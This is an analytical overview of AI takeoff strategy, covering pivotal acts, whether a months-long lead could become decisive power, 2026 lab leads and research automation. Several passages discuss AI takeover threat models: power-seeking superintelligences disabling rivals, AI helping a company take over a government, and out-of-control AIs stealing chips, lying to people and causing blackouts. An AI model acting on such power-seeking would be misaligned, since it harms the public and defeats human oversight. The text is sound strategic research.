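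One participant thought the debate should focus on particular outcomes rather than on acts and processes in general, because acts and processes can probably achieve different things. The immune system supports this, since some parts of it are easier than others for many actors to build. They could certainly make the internet more secure, because every company that fixes its own software helps. A worldwide shutdown network is much harder to build piece by piece, because a rogue AI needs only one country without it.

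### The cost of extra steps

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but didn't want people to consider only those. He expected that some fairly local, sudden action would be necessary. He also worried that plans with many steps and many actors would be harder to check for mistakes, and that committees would slow projects that might otherwise succeed.

Whether extra steps make a plan more or less reliable depends on whether all of them have to succeed. A plan with twenty essential steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, has only about a 36% chance of working. Other plans get more reliable as people add to them. Five independent safeguards that each catch half of all failures would together let through only about 3%. The shutdown part of the immune system is mostly the first kind of plan, because detection, judgement, communication and firing all have to work. Supervising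 AI systems, publishing safety research and securing software are closer to the second kind.

Bensinger's more serious objection was about time. He expected an AI to destroy the world within a few years of some group working out how to build AGI, unless a pivotal act or process finished first. He also expected careful projects to be much slower than careless ones. Further delay could make the careful projects too late, or push them to skip some safety work. The leader in the earlier example was already going to finish three months too late. If it also had to spend three months getting other institutions to agree, it would finish six months too late.

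For the same reason, Bensinger distinguished between two meanings of "safer". A step can make a project less likely to cause harm while leaving the world more likely to suffer harm from something else. When the FDA blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk of harm from the tests, but Bensinger thought the lack of testing did far more harm. He thought a careful AI project that submits to long reviews could make the same mistake, becoming harmless because it no longer has any influence on events.

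Bensinger strongly supported sensible ways of slowing the whole field while nobody was close to AGI, but objected to slowing a careful project while it was building and deploying AGI. A three-month safety check doesn't change the order in which companies finish if it applies to all of them, but it gives careless companies a three-month advantage if only the careful ones accept it.

His objection is also weaker in a nonlocal takeoff. If no project can stop the others, a careful project isn't racing to carry out a pivotal act, so it can't miss its chance by being delayed. A delayed project can still lose customers, researchers and influence over the rules, and these losses matter if the plan relies on the careful projects staying ahead as a group.

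#### Who has to take part

Voluntary agreements have a related weakness, because careful developers are most likely to sign them. Suppose fifteen careful groups each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five careless groups each have a 20% chance. Suppose also that the risks are independent and nobody can contain a failure.

| Agreement | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | about 76% |
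| The fifteen careful groups become perfectly safe | about 67% |
| The five careless groups become as safe as the careful ones were | about 33% |

Perfect behaviour by three-quarters of the groups reduces the risk by only about nine percentage points, while bringing the other quarter up to an ordinary level of care cuts it by more than half. A promise by careful companies might still help if it gives governments a standard to impose on everyone later, but until governments impose it, the five careless groups can carry on as before. Somebody has to be able to inspect those groups and stop them if they refuse to comply, so Yudkowsky's questions about the immune system apply to ordinary regulation too.

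## Can a short lead become the power to act alone?

Plans that spread the work over many actors rest on the assumption that no single project can stop the others. That may be true when a takeoff begins but no longer true a year later. A dozen companies could start within months of each other, but if progress then became fast enough, a lead of a few months might grow too large for the others to close, and a nonlocal takeoff would have become local.

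### What a few months are worth

Suppose a leader and a follower improve along the same curve. The follower is L months behind, and capability doubles every d months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

A leader four months ahead is twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. The follower can undo much of this advantage by copying. With monthly doubling, cutting the lead from four months to two leaves the leader only 4 times as capable.

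("Capability" has to mean something that can double, such as the amount of research a project's AIs do in a day. Nobody knows what it would mean to be twice as intelligent.)

The jump from 2 to 16 depends on the lead staying at four months while everything else speeds up. Kokotajlo once assumed this too, but later decided that the assumption had ruined his argument.

### Kokotajlo's correction

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo restated his argument that a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, then explained what was wrong with it. For much of history, he thought, a thirty-year lead in technology was not enough to conquer everyone else, but since the Industrial Revolution it probably has been. So the lead a conqueror needs seems to shrink as progress speeds up. If a takeoff is 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution,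 a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common.

The mistake was to confuse a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If a field produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 100 that nobody else knows, the leader is a year ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead.

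Whether the leader can collect secrets that fast depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only a little and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use.

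The same thing can happen in the formula. Suppose the leader's secrets make it twice as capable as anyone using public methods. If capability doubles every four months, that is a four-month lead. If the doubling time then falls to one month, the lead shrinks to one month, and the leader is still only twice as capable. With a four-month lead at that pace, it would be 16 times as capable. It can reach that factor only if it makes most of the new progress itself and keeps that progress to itself.

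Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. In the discussion that followed, he said the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, at least for a takeoff spread over many projects. A commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". But the original argument would still fail, because a leader that gets 90% of its ideas from public sources doesn't get far ahead in ideas either.

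He didn't rule out the possibility entirely. If one corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. The 30% is a guess, not a result of his model. The model does show that the number that matters is the share of a project's progress that it makes itself and keeps from others. A company whose own AIs did nearly all its research, as in a software intelligence explosion, could have a much higher share than any company whose researchers rely on everyone else's papers.

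### Copying at human speed

Kokotajlo returned to the subject in 2025, when he and Davidson argued about diffusion in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He pointed out that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If a country's AIs advanced its technology 100 times as fast as normal, foreign engineers would still need months to work out how its latest product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Spies would also lose their best sources, because hardly any humans would know the important secrets.

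Davidson replied that copying is designing with extra clues, so AI should speed up both. He and Kokotajlo had different followers in mind. Kokotajlo was thinking of human engineers, or AIs far behind the leader's, while Davidson was thinking of countries with AIs nearly as good as the leader's.

They then considered a follower six months behind in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write. Davidson estimated that this follower would have about a millionth of the leader's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). He thought the leader's advantage might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that copying could plausibly be too slow in that case.

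A millionfold gap in six months requires about twenty doublings, or one every nine days. At one doubling every three months, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 4, and the follower's AIs would be quite capable of reverse-engineering the leader's products. Kokotajlo's point about human-speed copying is a good one, but it applies fully only when the follower has little useful AI of its own, because between close rivals AI speeds up copying too.

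### From better AI to more power

Even a very large factor measures only what the AIs can do. An AI 16 times as good as its rival at designing robots still needs a factory to build them and electricity to run them. The AI's owner may have no soldiers, and a court can order its data centres to close. Factories, power supplies, armed forces and legal authority change more slowly than software, and they depend on outsiders. If the Germany of 1939 had been moved to the world of 1910, it would have had far better weapons than any other country, but it might soon have struggled to use them because the trade its military relied on did not yet exist.

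In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can spend its output on making more of them, and growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest version of this argument, an economy twice as large doubles in half the time, so the largest country outgrows all the others.

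Trade spoils this for a country with less than half of world output. The United States has about 25%, and the other 75% could trade among themselves and grow faster than it does. But leading in AI might raise its share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio between one country and the rest, since nobody can have 200% of world output.)

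The leader also relies on foreign suppliers. Davidson considers a case where trade suddenly ends and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and if its economy soon doubled every year or faster, it would recover quickly. He worries more about technology spreading to other countries. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so American AI companies would make the most money by directing workers abroad, for example in German factories. The new robots would then be in Germany, where local firms could take them apart.

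This didn't reassure Kokotajlo. European colonists built many railways and factories in Africa and India, but that didn't make Africans or Indians their equals.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to try this, building on existing chip export controls. He considers it less likely that one company would outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible".

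#### How fast the factories would have to grow

Davidson and Kokotajlo narrowed their disagreement to a question about physical capital. Davidson expected the leader's advantage in AI to fade once rapid software progress ended, because followers would reach roughly the same level. If industry still had years of growth ahead, followers could then catch up in industry too. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with the software boom, so the leader would already have an enormous industrial lead when others got comparable AI. Davidson agreed that a leader could win if it had more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six months of the software boom ending.

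That is demanding for a large country and much more so for a company. Suppose everyone else's capital stays constant. A country that starts with 25% of the total has to triple its capital, which means doubling it roughly every four months. A country that starts with 5% has to multiply its capital by 19, which means doubling it about every six weeks. A company that starts with 0.1% has to double its capital every 18 days. Davidson said it was hard to know whether doubling times would fall even below three months so soon.

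Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AIs could get around this in under three months at between 5% and 50%. They would work out the theory of tiny self-building machines, pay laboratories around the world to run the few experiments they needed, and build the machines. He also thought that a small country such as Israel could outgrow everyone else with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He first illustrated this by giving Israel 5% of the world's computing power and the United States more than ten times as much, but he withdrew those numbers because the United States would then catch up quickly. A lead in time therefore helps a project much less when its followers have more computing power.

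Existing companies might also resist. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson thought it could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo answered that the leader's AIs might hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or hire its suppliers to build a rival machine in less than six months. Rich companies already try all of these except hacking, and governments often block them. Kokotajlo's answer is strongest if the AIs are so capable that neither ASML nor the Dutch government can do much to resist, but it is disputed whether they would be that capable.

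Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a corporation could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a corporation taking over the US government rather than fighting it, through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, "and maybe some skullduggery". This would be a shorter route to acting alone, because the company would have the government's army and power stations and wouldn't need to build its own.

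### When an economic lead keeps growing

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, turns the dispute over growth and diffusion into a mathematical model. The model tracks the gaps between two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Better AI gets used more, and using it produces experience that improves it and income that pays for more hardware. Copying and the follower's own investment narrow the gaps. Sytsma says that the leader has a decisive economic advantage if the gaps reinforce themselves so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter.

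The simplest case has plenty of hardware and investors who respond quickly. Let x be the gap in the quality of AI and z the gap in how widely the blocs use it. When the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change at these rates (with Sytsma's symbols slightly simplified):

change in x = βz − ax

change in z = ρx − bz

Here a and b measure how fast each gap would close if left alone, β is how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how much better AI increases its use. If a and b are both positive, the blocs converge when

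ab > βρ

For example, suppose a and b are both 0.2 a year, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though each gap would have closed by itself. If a is negative, better AI directly helps the leader pull further ahead in AI, as in an intelligence explosion, and the gaps widen whatever the other numbers are.

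A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but it can later protect its lead, because the leader can spend its extra income on chips that the follower can't afford. Slow investment, by contrast, mostly delays the outcome.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen numbers. The table shows how often the blocs converged and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years.

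| Leader's head start | Converged (fast / slow investment) | Reached a 100-fold gap (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gap kept growing, but slowly. After twenty years, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

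The percentages in the table are shares of the assumptions that Sytsma tried, so they don't show that a three-month head start has a 40% chance or better of making one bloc supreme. He drew the number that decides whether an AI lead reinforces itself from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. Any positive value makes the blocs diverge, and five-eighths of the range is positive. About 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap had a positive value. The top of the range comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much AI could speed up software research, combined with an assumption that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying. The model therefore can't settle whether copying would keep up with the leader, because its assumptions partly determine the answer.

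Across the rows, a longer head start hardly changes whether the blocs diverge, but it does affect how far apart they get. This supports the idea that a small lead can become a large one if the feedback is strong enough. But even in the runs with an intelligence explosion, the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to appear, which is too slow for a project that has to stop its rivals within months.

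The follower can also try to slow the leader down. Sytsma tested a strong package of restrictions on the leader's technology, chips and supply chains, imposed once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in about 12% of the runs with an intelligence explosion and 93% of those without one, and they worked better when imposed earlier.

This analysis concerns whole blocs with their own workers, factories and governments. An AI company would need to buy much of its hardware from others and sell its services to earn income to reinvest. Sytsma also cautions that economic dominance doesn't by itself give anyone the power to coerce. A bloc with a hundredth of the leader's income may still have nuclear weapons.

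### Would several superintelligences last?

A project that can disable its rivals first doesn't need a hundred times their income. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this possibility in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several would end up shaping the future. They assume that the AIs seek power and act for themselves, so the first AI able to attack has reason to disable the others before they can interfere with it, and the others have reason to build defences.

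In their basic model, an attack permanently disables any rival that hasn't finished its defences, and finished defences always hold. Let L be the time by which the second AI lags behind the first, A the time it takes to prepare an attack, and D the time it takes to prepare a defence. The first AI wins if

A < L + D

So a leader doesn't need much of a lead if defending takes longer than attacking. Conversely, a lead longer than the attack time is enough however quickly the follower can defend itself. If the lag averages 60 days, attacks take about 6 and defences about 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is 15 days, attacks take 30 and defences 3, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. (The paper gives no units for these numbers, but the comparison is the same in any unit.)

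The length of the takeoff does not appear in the condition, because both AIs go through the same takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore disagree with Bostrom about an example in which an AI needs nine months to get from human level to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches crossover, which Bostrom thinks would give it a decisive strategic advantage. In the basic model, this gap in capability makes no difference, because only the three times in the condition matter.

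Bostrom is more convincing here, because a superintelligence should be able to plan an attack faster than an AI that has barely passed human level, and to defeat defences that would stop a weaker attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the course of the takeoff would matter again if success depended on relative capability. Their condition still usefully corrects the formula for the lead, since a factor of 16 helps little if the attack takes a year and the rival needs a week to make itself safe.

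Nobody knows how long attacks and defences would take. The paper uses computer security as a rough guide. There, attackers have the advantage when both sides make only a small effort. If each side finds one flaw in a large system, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker gets in. If the defender can find nearly all the flaws, the advantage may shift to defence.

More AIs make a single winner less likely. The leader has to beat all of them and divide its resources between attacks. If it had a 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of beating them all. An AI that isn't sure it's ahead also has more reason to defend itself, since another may strike first. The prospect of losing valuable trade, or of severe retaliation if an attack fails, could deter even an AI that knows it's ahead.

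An agreement not to attack would be harder to sustain. The follower could offer concessions, but these would weaken it, and the leader could accept them and attack anyway. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore assume that bargaining fails, though they acknowledge that large gains from trade could change this.

Under the model's assumptions, several superintelligences could continue to coexist if they arrived close together, could defend themselves quickly and were unsure which was ahead. But the model covers only one round of attack and defence. A world that still has several superintelligences after that round could become local later if one of them finds an attack that existing defences don't cover.

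### When a lead of months would be enough

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave out the time that a careful project needs to make its AI controllable before a pivotal act. If that work takes C months, the condition becomes

C + A < L + D

If the project has a four-month lead and spends three months on control, it has one month left before rivals catch up. If the rivals then need two weeks to protect themselves, the project has six weeks in total to prepare and carry out the act. If the act takes two months, the project is too late, no matter how impressive its AI is.

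For the lead to last even four months once progress speeds up, the project has to make most of its own progress and keep it secret. Its AI must also be improving fast enough for those months to matter. At one doubling a year, a four-month lead puts it ahead by a factor of only about 1.26. The project also needs enough computing power of its own to stay ahead of richer followers. It must be able to stop every dangerous rival, including any in countries with armies and nuclear weapons, before one of them protects itself or strikes back.

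Whether a short lead is enough depends as much on the kind of act as on the length of the lead. Sabotaging rivals' computers requires little besides software and might take only a few weeks, but it might not hold them back for long. Controlling the world's supply of AI chips could hold them back for much longer, but it requires inspectors, money, legal authority and probably armed force. A company could build or buy very little of that in four months. It would need a government on its side from the start, or an AI capable of persuading or taking over a government in that time.

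## How far ahead is the leading project now?

On public tests, the leading AI company in 2026 was weeks ahead of the second and months ahead of most others. Those leads are shorter than most of the ones Yudkowsky assumed in *AGI Ruin*, which ranged from six months to three years. But public tests don't cover unreleased models or measure how much a company's own research has sped up.

### Leads on public tests

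The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known measure of who is ahead. A single test usually becomes too easy for the best models within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

In July 2026 Epoch AI compared how long each model had stayed at the top. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

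Epoch counted models rather than companies, so this is weaker evidence for a nonlocal picture than it sounds. When a company replaces its own top model, Epoch counts a new stay at the top, even though the company hasn't lost its lead. On Epoch's July scores, OpenAI took first place with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and still held it six months later, after three more releases. On the scores Epoch had published in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro held first place for two weeks during that period.

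The order at the top is also uncertain. In June, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. In the July table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads again by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so some of the 17 changes are probably noise.

The time a rival takes to catch up is more informative. Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored almost the same, so Anthropic was about seven weeks behind OpenAI. Google was further behind. Its best score in the same table was 155, which OpenAI had passed almost five months earlier, in early February.

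The top two stayed close through the autumn. In September, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, which is closer to the work of building AI. In mid-November, the two highest-scoring models were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch had changed the index's statistical method earlier that month, so a recount might not give exactly 17 changes.

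More companies are nearly level on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports March 2026 ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. The ratings work like those in chess, so a 22-point gap means that Anthropic's model should win about 53% of votes against OpenAI's. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the best-placed Chinese companies, were 54 and 79 points behind Anthropic, whose model should win only about 61% of votes even against DeepSeek's. But voters judge ordinary answers, so two models can get similar ratings even if only one of them can run a research project.

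#### Models that anyone can download

A company's rivals include everyone who can copy what it has already done. Open-weight models add to these rivals because anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far these models trailed the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open model and found the latest date on which no model in the world was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

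Their criterion for catching up is lenient. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the test scores. If the open model's central estimate must be higher than the closed model's, the estimated lag grows to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.

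| Comparison | Average lag | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, ECI | 3 months | January 2023 to October 2025 |
| Open models behind closed ones, ECI | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | January to May 2026 |
| Chinese models behind American ones, ECI | 7 months (from 4 to 14) | Since 2023 |
| Open models behind closed ones, furniture-assembly test | About 7 months | 2026 |

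The third comparison comes from another Epoch AI study, which found that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. The last comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and uses questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The lag in hacking ability is also longer than four months.

A lag of only a few months can coincide with a large gap in ability. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4's release. By then, Fable 5 scored 60 on that index, compared with GLM-5.2's 51. On the ECI, the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months.

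### Models that companies hold back

All of these comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't test. Edwards and Emberson list this as a reason their figure may be too low, since leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch's table includes an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, marked as unreleased and without a score.

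A company can also use a model for its own research while it prepares the release. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, a chart published by OpenAI shows that its median researcher's daily AI use cost near zero in February 2026, around $150 in early July and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise began when staff got the model that OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra in September. If so, OpenAI's researchers had it for more than a month before customers did.

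Public scores understate the leading project's advantage only if it holds back its models for longer than its rivals do, and overstate it if the runner-up holds back its models for longer. If OpenAI and Anthropic each have an unreleased model two months ahead of their public one, the gap between them is the same as the gap between their public models.

### Computing power

A company with far more chips than anyone else could run more experiments and more automated researchers, and its rivals couldn't close that gap by reading its papers. Computing power is concentrated in a few companies, but none of them has most of it.

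Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At those rates, Anthropic's spending would double relative to OpenAI's in just under two and a half years. That is too slow to give either company a sudden advantage over the other, though smaller companies that can't raise that much will fall further behind.

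Having the most chips in one place has not been enough to lead. The world's largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by xAI's parent, SpaceX. In Epoch's July table, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149, about 12 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This compares two sites, not national totals. Some American chips also reach China despite export controls. A September 2026 Epoch *Data Insight* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but trade records alone can't prove smuggling.

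### How much research AI does

A local takeoff would begin with research inside the companies, and most of the figures on that research come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. A rise that large is hard to explain by rating errors alone, but it doesn't mean that research progressed 26% faster.

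Anthropic also says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, reviewing that code has become the bottleneck, because people still do it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If writing code takes half of a project's time, even an AI that writes code instantly can only halve the total time.

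*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other evidence. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a broader survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared research decisions by AI models with those by human researchers. Its model Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

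Outsiders have a little evidence that fits the companies' claims that AI is speeding up programming. Lee and Thomas Kwa studied contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Epoch AI reports that the share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. But writing a coding tool is only one part of AI research.

The evidence on overall progress is less dramatic. In the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This is also self-reported, and it doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up that would still matter. A company doing research 1.5 times as fast as a rival would gain six months of progress on it every year.

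None of these figures shows that one company is automating its research much faster than the others, because the companies don't publish the same measurements. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, predicted that the major American laboratories would all automate large parts of their research over the same year or two. If they do, they will all speed up, and none will necessarily pull ahead of the others.

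### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires three numbers whose product is more than 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research, which corresponds to Eth and Davidson's r, is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the third number they use 6.5, which they get from the relation between computing power and ECI scores. At that value, raising the ECI by one point takes roughly a 15% improvement in algorithms, so the acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point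 makes research at least 15% more productive.

To see whether it does, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the required 15%. Reaching 15% would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. If the real gain was only twofold, the rate is about 4% per point.

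This is good evidence that AI wasn't driving a runaway loop over the period as a whole, but weaker evidence about the end of it, because AI has been giving researchers more help over time. If the entire fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would have been about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. It assumes that r is 1, but Eth and Davidson's range was 0.5 to 2. The required gain would be 31% per point if r were 0.5 and 8% if r were 2.

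Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The note doesn't necessarily represent METR's view. They regard their numbers as a first draft, since nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI researchers or how fast their algorithms have improved since 2024.

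An acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and some AI research consists of such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress on algorithms could speed up while most other AI abilities lag behind. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of training, and further gains then depend on progress in a part where AI is less useful.

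#### Fast progress without a loop

A steep line on a chart of test scores doesn't show that AI is causing its own improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) explains why, using a model that compares how much each improvement in AI speeds up later research to how much harder the next improvement is to find. The ratio has to exceed 1 for improvements to build on each other. Buying more chips can make progress faster without changing the ratio. The ratio can also pass 1 before anyone notices, because the extra growth is slow at first.

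The model allows a nonlocal acceleration, which two laboratories can sustain together but neither can sustain alone. Suppose each improvement at one laboratory leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. If the laboratories keep everything secret, each improvement leads to only 0.7 more, and after ten rounds an initial gain has shrunk to about 3% of its size. If they share, each improvement leads to 1.1 more, and the gain has grown to about 2.6 times its size. Under these conditions, a leader that stopped sharing to protect its advantage would end its own acceleration.

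Nobody has measured these numbers for real companies. If one company's own number rose above 1, it could keep accelerating in secret and would no longer need the sharing that now keeps companies at similar levels of progress.

### Why scores may hide a lead in research

The ECI tests models on set tasks with known ways to mark them, but a researcher also has to choose a promising question, notice when a result is suspicious and decide when to give up. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. Those two had the highest ECI scores, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An internal model that did meet that standard might score only a few points higher on the ECI, yet give its company a far more useful research staff.

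Small differences in score can also compound. If each point makes research 9% more productive, a 2-point lead makes it about 19% more productive, and the 8-point gap between closed and open models makes it about twice as productive. At 15% per point, the 8-point gap would make it roughly three times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill between companies could become large gaps in power if progress starts to sustain itself.

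Scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a company can run, how well its staff use them, or what methods it has discovered but not yet put into a product. Two companies with equally good models could do very different amounts of research if one had ten times as many spare chips.

### Signs of a turn towards a local takeoff

If the lead grew in months while progress also sped up, that would be the clearest sign that the leading project is pulling ahead, because each change widens the gap in capability. The lag of open models grew from three months to four, which is a small step in that direction, but it doesn't measure how far the second company is behind the first. In 2026, the second company still looked to be weeks behind.

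One company might also stay in first place while its rivals release several new models, especially on private tests that nobody can prepare for. OpenAI's six months in first place are weaker evidence of a lead because Anthropic caught up within weeks.

Changes in how a company uses its chips could matter more than its scores. If the leading company stopped selling its best model despite heavy demand and gave most of its computing power to its own research, it would look like the projects Kokotajlo expected to "go quiet". But companies also hold back unsafe models, which looks the same from outside. An inspector could tell the difference by checking whether the company's researchers were still using the model.

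It would be more worrying if one company's progress kept accelerating while its staff and chip supply stayed the same. This would point to a local takeoff rather than a shared one only if its rivals' progress stayed slower. Checking this would require companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AIs, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask for all three and think companies could share them.

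## Can many careful actors contain one careless one?

On public tests in 2026, the second-place AI company was only weeks behind the leader, which is too close for either to stop the other. If the gap stays that small, one project could lose control of a dangerous AI while many comparable AIs remain under control. If the owners of those AIs can limit the damage, nobody has to take drastic action. Otherwise, somebody has to stop every careless project beforehand, and no project has a large enough lead to do that alone.

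### The advantages of an AI out of control

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked in a 2022 post what it takes to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs, and his series on brain-like AGI gives reasons to expect this to be hard. Byrnes argues that out-of-control AGIs have "asymmetric advantages" over good ones (quoted by a reader, Max Ra). They can steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also don't have to get people with different views to cooperate.

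Suppose two equally capable AIs each need ten thousand more chips. The well-behaved one has to ask its company, which has to find the money and the electricity. The other breaks into data centres and uses the chips there. In a conflict between them, the well-behaved AI also has to keep hospitals and power stations running, while the other may gain from shutting them down.

Not being constrained by human disagreement may matter most in a nonlocal takeoff, because the defenders are many separate companies and governments. The more equal they are, the less any of them can do without the others' consent.

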